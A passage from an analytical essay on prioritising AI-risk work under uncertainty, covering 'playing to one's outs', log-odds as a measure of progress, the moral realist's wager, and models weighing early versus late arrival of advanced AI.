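A Magic player knows which cards are in her deck, so she can list her outs, the draws that could still win her the game. Commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that nobody has such a list for AI. An apparent out may not be real, and the outs a person can think of may be a small share of those that exist. One commenter added that an out can also be the next few turns going less badly than expected. Karnofsky's story of success by luck is an AI example, and although nobody can plan around such an out in detail, people can easily ruin it.

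Suppose a colleague of the planner is sure that world C is real and that his scheme is the only hope. Humanity's chance of survival in C is 2%. His scheme contributes 0.5 percentage points of that, and outs he hasn't thought of contribute the other 1.5. He persuades the field to commit fully to his scheme, which doubles its contribution to 1 point. But the effort draws researchers away from other work and makes governments distrust the field, which halves the contribution of the other outs to 0.75 points. Humanity's chance of survival falls to 1.75%, although he believes he has doubled it.

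The scheme could also do harm outside C. Like the drastic gamble in an earlier example, it would make things worse overall if it lowered the chance of success enough in B, the contested world. The colleague overlooks such losses because he assumes his scheme is the only hope.

A commenter noticed that people usually make this assumption without realising it, simply by forgetting to ask whether any other approach could work. The commenter also pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so advice to play to one's outs could do net harm even if only a few readers took it as permission for desperate measures.

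Ladish replied that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is only partly reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people. His better argument was that too few people were trying to make good plans, which he thought was a bigger problem than the dangerous ones.

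The number of players matters too. In Magic, one person controls the whole hand. Another commenter imagined 100 people without shared leadership, each playing to their own outs, and expected them to work at cross-purposes much of the time. For example, someone who thinks the only hope is for a careful company to reach advanced AI first will want to speed that company up, while someone who is counting on a treaty will want to slow it down. Even if each plan is the best one given its own assumption, the two together may achieve nothing.

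### Comfortable improbabilities

Yudkowsky's post had already warned against a version of this argument, and Ladish repeated the warning. A comfortable improbability is an unlikely assumption that a person adopts because the alternative is too bleak to plan around. She learns something discouraging, reasons that she is doomed if it is true, and decides she may as well assume it is false.

Yudkowsky's most basic objection to betting everything on an improbable assumption was that humanity survives in worlds where people keep facing the facts and working on the problem, so that they are ready to take advantage when something unexpectedly makes it easier. He also complained that people seldom stop at one comfortable assumption. They are tempted to add another with each new piece of bad news, and few keep count. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being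 true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.1%. Even if the argument for such a bet were sound, he thought, a person could use it only once in her life.

The formula doesn't limit her to one assumption. If her choices really made no difference outside the assumed world, she could make any number of assumptions and still choose correctly. But the more assumptions she makes, the closer to zero that difference has to be. Suppose her plan would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points in the 0.1% world, which is worth 0.04 points overall. A dull alternative that raises it by only 0.05 points in all the other worlds, an improvement she would probably have rounded down to zero, is worth slightly more, at 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 points.

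Yudkowsky also thought that such schemes are less likely to work than they appear. He compared alignment to building rockets or securing computers, where surprises usually make things worse. He guessed that a scheme that seemed certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and that one that seemed 40% likely would have no chance. He gave no data for these figures, and the second can't be right as a general rule, because some long shots in difficult fields do succeed. But it is reasonable to lower the estimates, because a person who has searched through many schemes for one that offers hope will tend to find one whose faults she has overlooked.

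### Preparing for unspecified surprises

Yudkowsky wanted people to prepare for good surprises in general instead of betting on a particular one, because he thought some good surprise was much more likely than the specific one a person might hope for. In late 2021 he gave the example of a trustworthy team able to run large machine-learning projects without publishing the results. Using almost any good surprise would probably require such a team, so he wanted to build one before anyone knew what the surprise would be.

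General preparation can be better than preparing for one particular surprise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 20 mutually exclusive surprises, each with a 1% chance of happening. If one happens and people are unprepared, humanity has a 10% chance of survival. Preparing for one particular surprise raises that to 50% if it happens, which adds 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. General preparation raises it only to 15%, but does so for all 20 surprises, which adds 0.20 × 5 = 1 point. The specific preparation would be better if its surprise had more than a 2.5% chance of happening. It would also help to learn that a surprise was coming early enough to switch to preparing for it specifically.

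Yudkowsky thought general preparation also requires honesty. If people who want to save the world exaggerate how much hope there is to raise money, others will have no reason to believe them when real hope appears and everyone suddenly needs to cooperate. He thought public panic would do similar damage by associating the warning with people who can't control themselves.

His advice is consistent with his claim that surprises are usually bad. Suppose someone puts humanity's chance of success at 0.1%. She might think there is a 99% probability that news will lower her estimate to 0.05%, and a 1% probability that it will raise it to about 5%. The average is still 0.1%. She should expect bad news, but half of humanity's chance of success lies in the 1% of cases where the news is good.

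### Log odds as a measure of progress

Yudkowsky defined dignity as the log odds of humanity's survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. A doubling raises the probability of survival by very different amounts, depending on the starting odds.

| Chance of survival | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
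| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Doubling the odds of success when the chance is one in three raises that chance by about 167 times as much as doubling them when it is 0.1%. Yudkowsky thought humanity was at the flat bottom of the logistic success curve, where the chance of success still rounds to 0% after it doubles. He thought people who looked only at that probability would see no reason to continue.

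Such contributions could add up on a log-odds scale, where each doubling of the odds counts equally. Starting from a 0.1% chance of success, ten doublings of the odds bring the chance to just over 50%. The first five raise it to about 3%, and the last five add the other 47 points. Without the first five, however, the last five would have raised it only to about 3%. Someone whose early work doubles the odds can therefore reasonably count it as a tenth of the progress from 0.1% to 50%.

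*MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short account of Yudkowsky's post, describes three ways to avoid paralysis when survival looks very unlikely. People can change their psychology, which is ideal but hard. They can change their beliefs and decide that something they can do makes survival likely. Or they can change their goal from survival to increasing the log odds of survival, as Yudkowsky suggested. Changing the goal doesn't change a person's beliefs about the facts, but it can still lead to different decisions.

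A commenter on Ladish's post defended the change by arguing that someone comparing two plans may see no difference in the chance of survival, because both chances round to zero, but still be able to tell that one plan is a more serious attempt. This is plausible for familiar kinds of plans, but it relies on that person's sense of seriousness being a good guide to what helps, and a well-run project on the wrong problem might look very dignified.

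### Why average log odds can penalise learning

Log odds always rank two known probabilities in the same order as the probabilities do. A reader of "Death with Dignity" pointed out that the rankings can differ when people average over uncertain results.

Compare a sure 0.5% chance of survival with a fair coin toss that leads to either a 0.1% chance or a 1% chance. The coin toss gives humanity an overall chance of (0.1% + 1%) ÷ 2 = 0.55%, so it is the better option. In log odds, its average is

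½ × ln(0.001/0.999) + ½ × ln(0.01/0.99) = −5.75,

while the sure 0.5% has log odds of ln(0.005/0.995) = −5.29. Someone who maximises average log odds would choose the sure 0.5%, although it makes survival less likely. By her measure, the coin toss is only as good as a sure 0.32%.

Following the same rule can also lead her to refuse useful information. Suppose her overall estimate is 0.55%, because she thinks a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance of survival are equally likely. A free test would show which is correct. If the chance is 1%, she can adjust her plans and raise it to 1.3%, so taking the test increases her overall chance from 0.55% to 0.7%. But her average log odds after the test are equivalent to a sure 0.36%, which is lower than 0.55%, so under the rule she should decline the test, even though the rule is meant to keep people facing reality.

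Above 50% the error reverses, because the log odds curve bends the other way. Someone following the rule would choose a coin toss between a 90% and a 99.9% chance of success, which averages about 95%, over a guaranteed 97% chance.

A reply in the same discussion compared the rule to a gambler's method of choosing how much to bet. *The Kelly Criterion* introduces this method with the example of a gambler who has $100 and can bet 300 times on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting $1 on heads each time earns an average of $60. Betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but the gambler is almost certain to go bankrupt. To maximise the average logarithm of his wealth, he bets 20% of what he has on every toss, which typically leaves him with about $42,000.

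According to the reply, people should improve log odds in the short term for the same reason, while absolute probability remains the long-term goal. The comparison holds only if people expect further opportunities to improve the odds, don't expect any single opportunity to add a large amount of probability, and have enough opportunities to get them out of the flat part of the curve.

The objector correctly answered that someone who expects a series of improvements should already have included them in her estimate. If she is confident that others will supply nine of the ten doublings, humanity's chance is already about 34%, not 0.1%, and her own doubling is worth 17 percentage points by the ordinary calculation. If she gives those nine doublings a small chance, she should multiply the 17 points by that chance. In either case, the value of her work depends on probabilities, and log odds are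 only a convenient way to add up the steps.

A contributor to the discussion of *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* adds that the gambler's method maximises the long-term growth of his money whatever his preferences, but maximises his expected utility only if he values each doubling of his wealth equally. Doublings of the chance of survival aren't equally valuable, since going from 30% to 60% is a gain 30 times as large as going from 1% to 2%. Humanity also doesn't get to play 300 rounds.

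Taken literally, the rule even works against preparing for surprises. In the earlier example, news that would raise humanity's chance to about 5% had a 1% chance of arriving. A project that doubles the odds only if that news arrives adds 0.046 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. A project that improves the odds by 10% whatever happens adds about 0.01 points. The first is almost five times as good, but the second scores higher under the rule, adding 0.14 bits on average compared with 0.01. A planner can avoid this mistake by averaging the probabilities first, then converting the result to log odds if she still finds that helpful.

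### The moral realist's wager

An old argument for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, has the same form as playing to one's outs. According to this wager, what people do matters only if moral realism is true, so they should assume that it is. Tomasik describes the wager in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* and rejects it because what people do would still matter to them if moral realism were false.

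Carlsmith examines a version of the wager about moral facts that exist independently of minds and can't be reduced to facts about the natural world. He described this kind of realism in an earlier post, *The despair of normative realism bot*. He thinks it is implausible, and so do some of the people who wager on it. To test how serious they are, he imagines that an angel called Martha, who knows the truth about ethics, offers them a deal. She will pay them $100 if this kind of realism is true, but if it is false, she will burn them, their families and a hundred innocent children alive.

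Someone who gives realism a 1% chance and thinks nothing matters if realism is false should accept the deal, because by their own calculation it is worth a dollar and has no downside. Yet accepting it means a 99% chance that more than a hundred people burn. Carlsmith would refuse, and he hopes that people who endorse the wager will reconsider once they think about cases like this.

One reason to refuse is that the wager leaves out a third possibility, in which the natural world is all there is and things still matter. Even a small credence in this possibility can outweigh everything else when the harm is large enough. If the person shifts one percentage point of credence from "nothing matters" to this view, the deal carries a 1% chance of a massacre that matters and a 1% chance of $100.

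Carlsmith uses a choice between two buttons to make people state how much credence they give the view that lives matter even if realism is false. The red button saves one life if realism is true, and the blue button saves N lives if it is false. Suppose someone gives realism 10%, this view 1%, and the view that nothing matters 89%. If she counts only lives that matter, she should be indifferent when N is 10, because 10% × 1 = 1% × 10. At N = 9 she would press the red button, choosing a 10% chance of saving one person over a 90% chance of saving nine. Carlsmith would press the blue button even if it had only a 50% chance of saving one life.

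Some defenders answer that things would matter more if realism were true. If they would matter ten times as much, the point of indifference rises from 10 lives to 100. But the same reasoning favours any theory on which the stakes are even higher. Carlsmith suggests that the commands of a god might outrank a philosopher's abstract moral facts, and that the commands of an invented monster would outrank both if the claim made for them were extravagant enough.

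His deeper objection is that people would still care about not being burned even if nothing mattered in the realist's sense. The absence of moral facts doesn't give anyone a reason to be indifferent. He illustrates this with three tribes that guard the same kind of temple. The first believes that a god floats above its temples, the second believes that the god is the temples, and the third has stopped believing in the god but still loves the temples. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to the first two tribes' temples and burn the third tribe's thousand temples. If the tribes count only what protects the god, they seem to lose nothing by accepting, but the third tribe would object to counting that way.

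Defenders of the wager can reply that a desire without a moral fact behind it gives no reason to act. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have settled that question, and he grants that the wager is better than despair for someone who would otherwise stop caring about anything. But defenders who reply this way assume that only moral facts should count in the decision, which is what the two sides disagree about.

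The wager and the plan to play to one's outs both treat some worlds as offering no leverage, but for different reasons. A Magic player without a fireball gets the same result whatever she chooses. Accepting or refusing Martha's deal leads to very different results even if realism is false, and anyone who accepts it has to say that the difference then has no value, which Carlsmith and Tomasik deny. In AI planning, the usual mistake is factual. People say that the position is lost unless X holds when they have only failed to think of other outs, or that their actions make no difference without X when those actions could destroy the other outs.

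Carlsmith also separates acting on an assumption from believing it. Someone who assumed realism was true would expect to collect the $100, even after watching a friend accept the same deal and burn. One of Carlsmith's friends wondered whether to become less confident in evolution because it fits badly with moral realism. Carlsmith advised against it, since a person can give realist worlds more weight in a decision without changing any belief about biology.

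Martha's deal can also test the claim that only the worlds with X count. Anyone who makes this claim can ask how much harm they would accept in the other worlds for a slightly better chance in the worlds with X. If they would refuse even a small sacrifice in world B, they don't believe that the situation is hopeless without X, and they should give B some weight in their plans.

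## Whether to plan for early or late arrival of advanced AI

The planner has so far sorted possible worlds by how hard success is, but she could also sort them by when advanced AI arrives. The value of some grants depends more on that date than on the difficulty. Training students achieves nothing if AI takes over AI research next year, and a detailed plan for using today's safety methods may be obsolete if that doesn't happen until 2045. The most developed use of decision weights (credence times leverage) has been on this question of timing.

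In 2020, five years before he published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo publicly asked whether there are general reasons, apart from probability, to prepare for early or late arrival. He had come to expect advanced AI sooner and was rethinking his priorities, but he was unsure how the reasons balanced. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), lists four arguments for planning for early arrival and five for planning for late arrival. He notes that people have paid far more attention to how likely each date is than to how much they could achieve if AI arrived then.

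### Arguments for preparing for early arrival

If advanced AI arrives in three years, few people will have worked on making it safe. If it arrives in twenty, governments, universities and companies will probably have joined in. Suppose the world will spend 5,000 researcher-years on safety in the early case and 50,000 in the late one. In the threshold model described earlier, the chance that one more researcher-year makes the difference is inversely proportional to total effort, so it is ten times as high in the early case.

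Early arrival is also easier to prepare for, because the world will still resemble today's. Someone preparing for 2028 knows which companies will probably build the technology, roughly how they will do it and who will be president of the United States. Someone preparing for 2045 has to guess all of this. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also thinks that people reason better about problems that are close and concrete.

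Work for late arrival can often wait. Suppose ten researchers in 2026 think that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in 2031 and in 2041. If they spend the first five years entirely on the early case, they put 50 researcher-years into it. If AI hasn't arrived by then, they still have ten years, or 100 researcher-years, for the late case. But if they spend those first five years on projects that pay off in 2041 and AI arrives in 2031, they have no time left to work on the early case.

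Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and he thinks work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. For instance, rules for today's AI companies could still help in 2040, while a programme for schoolchildren will have produced few experts by 2028. His argument is weaker for technical research, because a new kind of AI could make methods designed for current systems useless.

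### Arguments for preparing for late arrival

People who start now can have more resources later. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

This growth helps less than it seems if everyone else's effort is growing too. If the community becomes six times as large while total effort on AI safety becomes twelve times as large, its share of the work falls by half. In the threshold model, that share determines how likely the community is to make the difference. The argument from growing resources and the argument from neglect therefore both depend on this share, and which argument is stronger depends on whether the community or the rest of the world grows faster.

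Some work has to start now because its steps must happen in order. Diplomats may need years of smaller agreements before they can negotiate a treaty, and a movement grows as each year's members recruit the next year's. Many people in the field are at the start of their careers and will be more influential in 2040 than in 2028. Anyone who thinks President Trump's administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI also has a reason to prepare for dates after his term ends in January 2029.

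Delaney's list also includes two arguments about risk that seem to conflict. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in advanced AI arriving unusually early, so people should prepare for early arrival. If catastrophe is very likely, most of the hope probably lies in it arriving late, so people should prepare for late arrival.

These arguments resemble the rules of assuming failure and assuming success, and the p(1 − p) rule shows when each is right. Suppose an optimist expects a 70% chance of success if AI arrives early and 95% if it arrives late. Leverage is then 0.21 in the early case and about 0.05 in the late case, so she should favour planning for early arrival. A pessimist who expects 2% and 20% gets leverages of about 0.02 and 0.16, so he should favour planning for late arrival. Both think more time makes success more likely, but they disagree about how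 high the risk is to begin with. Both should still separate easy worlds from hard ones before applying the rule.

Delaney finds the arguments for planning for early arrival slightly stronger. He suggests acting on "30th percentile timelines", meaning the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will have arrived. That date falls somewhere between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's forecast from March 2026, and at about the beginning of 2029 on the forecast Kokotajlo held at that time. Delaney calls his rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their effect across all possible arrival dates.

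### MacAskill and Taylor's model

The philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor published a more detailed comparison for Forethought in January 2026. They considered worlds in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They looked only at leverage, leaving aside the probability of each date.

Their model uses two quantities. P is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and V is the value of the future if people avoid one. V runs from 0, which is as bad as a takeover, to 1, the best future people could achieve. If an action changes P₀ to P₁ and V₀ to V₁, its benefit is

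P₁V₁ − P₀V₀ = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀).

The term with P₁ − P₀ is takeover impact, the gain from reducing the risk, and the term with V₁ − V₀ is trajectory impact, the gain from improving the future. Suppose P is 60% and V is 0.20. Raising P to 61% is worth 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. Raising V to 0.21 instead is worth 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006, three times as much, though it may be much harder to do.

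To estimate V for each date, MacAskill and Taylor assumed that almost all the value lies in futures close to the best possible. They then multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding a takeover and on success in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
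| Avoiding other global catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, V | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Power is extremely concentrated if fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. People's values are good enough if careful reflection would lead them to a near-best future. The row on reflection and bargaining covers the ways such people could still fail to reach one, such as committing to a view too early or being unable to make deals with people who want other things.

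Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Her 2035 future is therefore 75% more valuable than her 2045 future, not 93% as the note states. The order of the three dates stays the same.

Both of them rate 2035 highest because one danger falls over time while another rises. Taylor's estimates about power are an example. In 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does, which contributes about 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining the advantage and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it does, which adds 5 points. By 2035 the American contribution has fallen to about 5 points because slower progress gives institutions more time to react, but the Chinese contribution has risen to 15. By 2045 the American contribution is about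 2 points and the Chinese about 25.

The low value for 2045 therefore depends heavily on the United States losing its lead. Forethought argues that China will have had time by then to build its own advanced chip industry and may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about two countries' industries almost twenty years ahead.

The advantage of 2035 over 2027 has an even weaker basis, because most of it comes from the two rows about values, reflection and bargaining. If 2027 had the same figures as 2035 in those rows, the 2035 future would be only 4% more valuable by Taylor's estimates and 6% by MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the row on reflection and bargaining.

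### What the model implies for researchers and funders

In the published figures, Taylor estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and MacAskill estimates that it is worth 54% more. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 points (using Taylor's estimate) or 1.5 points (using MacAskill's) in the 2027 case.

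Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test, because if time is short, skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders are less likely to pass it, and Forethought suggests they concentrate on dates closer to 2035. If advanced AI arrives later, progress near the end may also be slower, which could give funders a long time to pay for many trustworthy AI workers.

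For trajectory impact, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for advanced AI to arrive around 2045. More safety research and slower progress should make a takeover less likely by then, so more of the work would have an effect. They couldn't tell whether people would be in a better or worse position to improve the future by that date. People would understand the problems better, but they would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI.

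None of these comparisons accounts for how likely each case is. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 case and by one in the 2035 case. On Taylor's figures, her leverage is 2 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.6 times as great in the 2027 case, so she should prepare for 2027 unless she thinks the 2035 case is more than 1.6 times as likely. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 1.3 times.

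MacAskill and Taylor at first expected late arrival to lead to the most valuable futures, but they changed their minds when they considered China. They admit that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily have put 2027 first, so the model can't support a firm ranking of dates. It does support the general point they consider more important than the numbers, which is that planners should multiply any reduction in risk by the value of what it saves.

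Taylor and MacAskill's disagreement about the size of V may matter more than the ranking. Taylor's values are three to five times MacAskill's. If V is only 0.044, as MacAskill estimates, a future without a takeover will usually fall far below the best possible one. Someone who accepts that figure therefore has more reason to work on trajectory impact, whenever they expect advanced AI to arrive.

### When the important decisions will happen

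In *Timelines to what?* (June 2026), a post on Multiplier, the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, Levin asks when people will make the decisions that matter most, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. He points out that people may make some of these decisions years before AI is dangerous and others afterwards, if they survive. He takes rough shares of importance from Greenblatt, who puts 15% before 2029 and 40% after 2036, and multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage.

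| Period | Share of importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Decision weight | Weight if the 3 and the ⅓ change places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45.0 | 44% | 3% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25.0 | 24% | 15% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20.0 | 19% | 12% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13.3 | 13% | 71% |

The period before 2029 has the smallest share of importance but the largest weight. The last column uses the same shares with the first and last multipliers swapped, and the result is almost completely different. (Its figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

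Levin says his multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and he thinks the true ratios could as easily be larger as smaller. The swapped multipliers are extreme, but someone might choose similar ones, such as a 17-year-old who can't do much before 2029 and who thinks early arrival is almost hopeless anyway.

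Another problem with the calculation is that its shares describe when people make decisions, while the arguments for its multipliers are about whether AI arrives early or late. Governments could make an important decision in 2028 about AI that arrives in 2040. The multiplier of 3 shouldn't automatically apply to work on that decision, because many other people will have time to work on the same problem before 2040.

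Levin applies his method to a choice about a master's degree in public policy. The student would study from January 2027 to December 2028 and do no other useful work in that time. The degree would then make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference.

If she plans around a single date, such as the end of 2033, she compares seven years of work without the degree to five years at 1.4 times the effect, and the two options tie at 7. With the shares of importance, working immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so she should study. With leverage included, working immediately scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 and the degree still scores 63, so she should start work.

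The decision changes when the multiplier for the years before 2029 passes 1.2, because 15 × 1.2 + 45 = 63. Levin's conclusion would still hold if the correct multiplier were half his estimate of 3, but not if early work had no special leverage. The multiplier for the years after 2036 changes the table a great deal but has no effect on the choice. Someone making a particular decision may need far fewer estimates than the full calculation requires.

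### Forecasts that change within months

Greenblatt has revised his forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he roughly halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he nearly doubled his probability that this would happen by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. By full automation he means that a leading AI company would slow down by only about 5% if it fired all its human researchers. He warned that his guesses were unstable and had shifted noticeably in the previous week.

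Many people revised their forecasts again in November 2026. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

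Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think it likely that in 2027 a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Before the report, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

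Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data and said that publishing it could help competitors. The estimate also relies on scores in well-specified tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on the messier tasks of real work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts implied. Both findings could be correct, since AI may be improving quickly at tasks that are easy to check and slowly at the rest. If so, the arrival date depends on how much of AI research is easy to check, which nobody outside the companies knows well.

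Suppose the November news leads the planner to double the share of importance before 2029, from 15% to 30%, and shrink the other shares in proportion. The decision weight of that period then rises from 44% to 65% with Levin's multipliers, and from 3% to 7% with the swapped multipliers. Even a large revision of the forecast changes her weights much less than the disagreement about leverage does, so she would probably learn more by spending an hour on what she could achieve by 2028 than on the latest forecast.

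Some people concluded from the same news that advanced AI must be delayed. The researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The planner can't determine the value of such a pause from the comparisons between early and late worlds. In Forethought's model, late worlds are safer partly because AI arrives late when it is hard to improve, and that difficulty also slows its progress at the end. A pause would give people more time without making AI any harder to improve. To estimate its value, she would have to consider what people would do with the extra time.

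### Planning for a broad range of dates

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) argued that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates rather than choose between short and long timelines. One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone confident in a narrow range has to assume that people who disagree with them almost never see the situation more clearly.

Ord's other reason is that many of these people are very uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo, then the best-known advocate of short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task. His median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided this forecast by American presidential terms, which gave a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones. Someone who prepared only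 for the most likely term would be unprepared in 65% of cases.

The November forecasts weaken this reason, because several people who used to give wide ranges now expect a decisive change within about a year. But experts still disagree, and the evidence behind the new forecasts is mostly secret. A planner can reasonably give 2027 and 2028 much more probability than she did in the spring and still keep a substantial share for the 2030s and later.

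Ord warns about two ways of misusing uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. The first is to believe it will arrive late because that is convenient and experts can't rule it out. Early arrival still needs planning for even if it is unlikely, just as a mayor can't ignore a nearby volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. The second is to wait until the date is clear. Ord thinks only crude and hurried measures will be left by then.

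Long projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimated that a book takes about five years to have much influence and that there was a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, so a book would keep 80% of its value. He once feared he had no time to write *The Precipice* (2020), but now considers it one of the best things he has done.

The figure of 80% accounts only for probability. Suppose work has three times as much leverage if AI arrives within five years. The early case then has a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the late case 0.8, so a project that helps only in the late case keeps 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 57%, of its value. To match a project that works equally well in both cases, it would have to help about 1.75 times as much in the late case. Ord recognises that neglect adds to the value of immediate work and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if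 a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after they take AI into account. This is plausible because a person's best option is often several times as good as the next one.

Planning for the late arrival of advanced AI also means planning for a different world. In 2017 there were no large language models, and by 2035 the leading companies, the technology and public opinion may have changed as much again. Ord therefore favours work that would still be useful after these changes, such as founding a research field or training people, over work designed for today's companies and politicians.

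### Dividing the work

No single person has to prepare for every date. Ord applies his argument mainly to all work on AI risk taken together. He thinks governments, universities and the public do too little to prepare for early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may be doing too little for late arrival. A reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, the forum version of MacAskill and Taylor's note, also thought the field neglects later dates. *Multiplier* is less critical, since Levin suspects that the field's effort is already close to his decision weights. Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should still focus on early arrival. Delaney would like an analysis of how the field divides its effort, which would help settle the matter.

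The right choice for one person depends on what the others are doing. Suppose early arrival deserves 60% of the weight and late arrival 40%, and each doubling of the number of people working on either case helps equally. A field of 100 people should put 60 on early arrival and 40 on late. If 80 already work on early arrival and 20 on late, the value of one more person is proportional to 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 for early arrival and 40 ÷ 20 = 2 for late. The next person should therefore prepare for late arrival, even though she gives it less weight. Her 60% and 40% should not already reflect how many people work on each case, or she will count that twice.

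The arrival dates a person should plan for also depend on their skills and position. Delaney recommends that staff at leading AI developers and officials in key government posts concentrate on very early dates, and that high-school students concentrate on later ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Work on American government policy is useful for almost any arrival date, while work on policy in China and medium-sized countries matters more if advanced AI arrives later.

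The planner can apply the same reasoning to two possible grants in world B, where the chance of success is 50%. Paying experienced researchers would improve the odds of success by 10% if AI arrives before 2030 and by 5% if it arrives later. Training students would have no effect if AI arrives before 2030 and would improve the odds by 12% if it arrives later. If she gives early arrival a 40% chance, funding researchers adds 1.68 percentage points to the chance of success in B, and training students adds 1.70. If she gives it 45%, the figures are 1.74 and 1.56. A change of five percentage points in her forecast therefore reverses the ranking, and Greenblatt's forecast moved by more than that in early 2026. If each grant would fund the strongest candidates first and weaker ones after that, she should divide the money between the two grants.

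## Scenarios between catastrophe and safety

The planner's two possible grants, one for experienced researchers and one for students, do most of their good in world B, where people might succeed or fail. Some people doubt that such a world exists. They expect advanced AI to be either harmless or fatal, and conclude that nobody's work will make a difference.

### The excluded-middle argument

Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

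- AI is either safe by default or fatal whatever people do.
- If it is safe by default, work on safety is unnecessary.
- If it is fatal whatever people do, work on safety is useless.
- Work on safety is therefore wasted.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The two "if" premises are true almost by definition, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the either-or premise at the top.

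That premise claims that the result would be the same whatever people did. It is easy to accept because it sounds like a much weaker claim, that AI either will or won't cause a catastrophe, which is true by the law of excluded middle. The philosopher Michael Dummett discussed the same mistake in 1964, with the example of a Londoner in an air raid. The man reasons that he will either die in the raid or survive it, so going to a shelter is either useless or unnecessary. He is right that one of the two will happen, but if he stays out and dies, it doesn't follow that he would have died in the shelter too.

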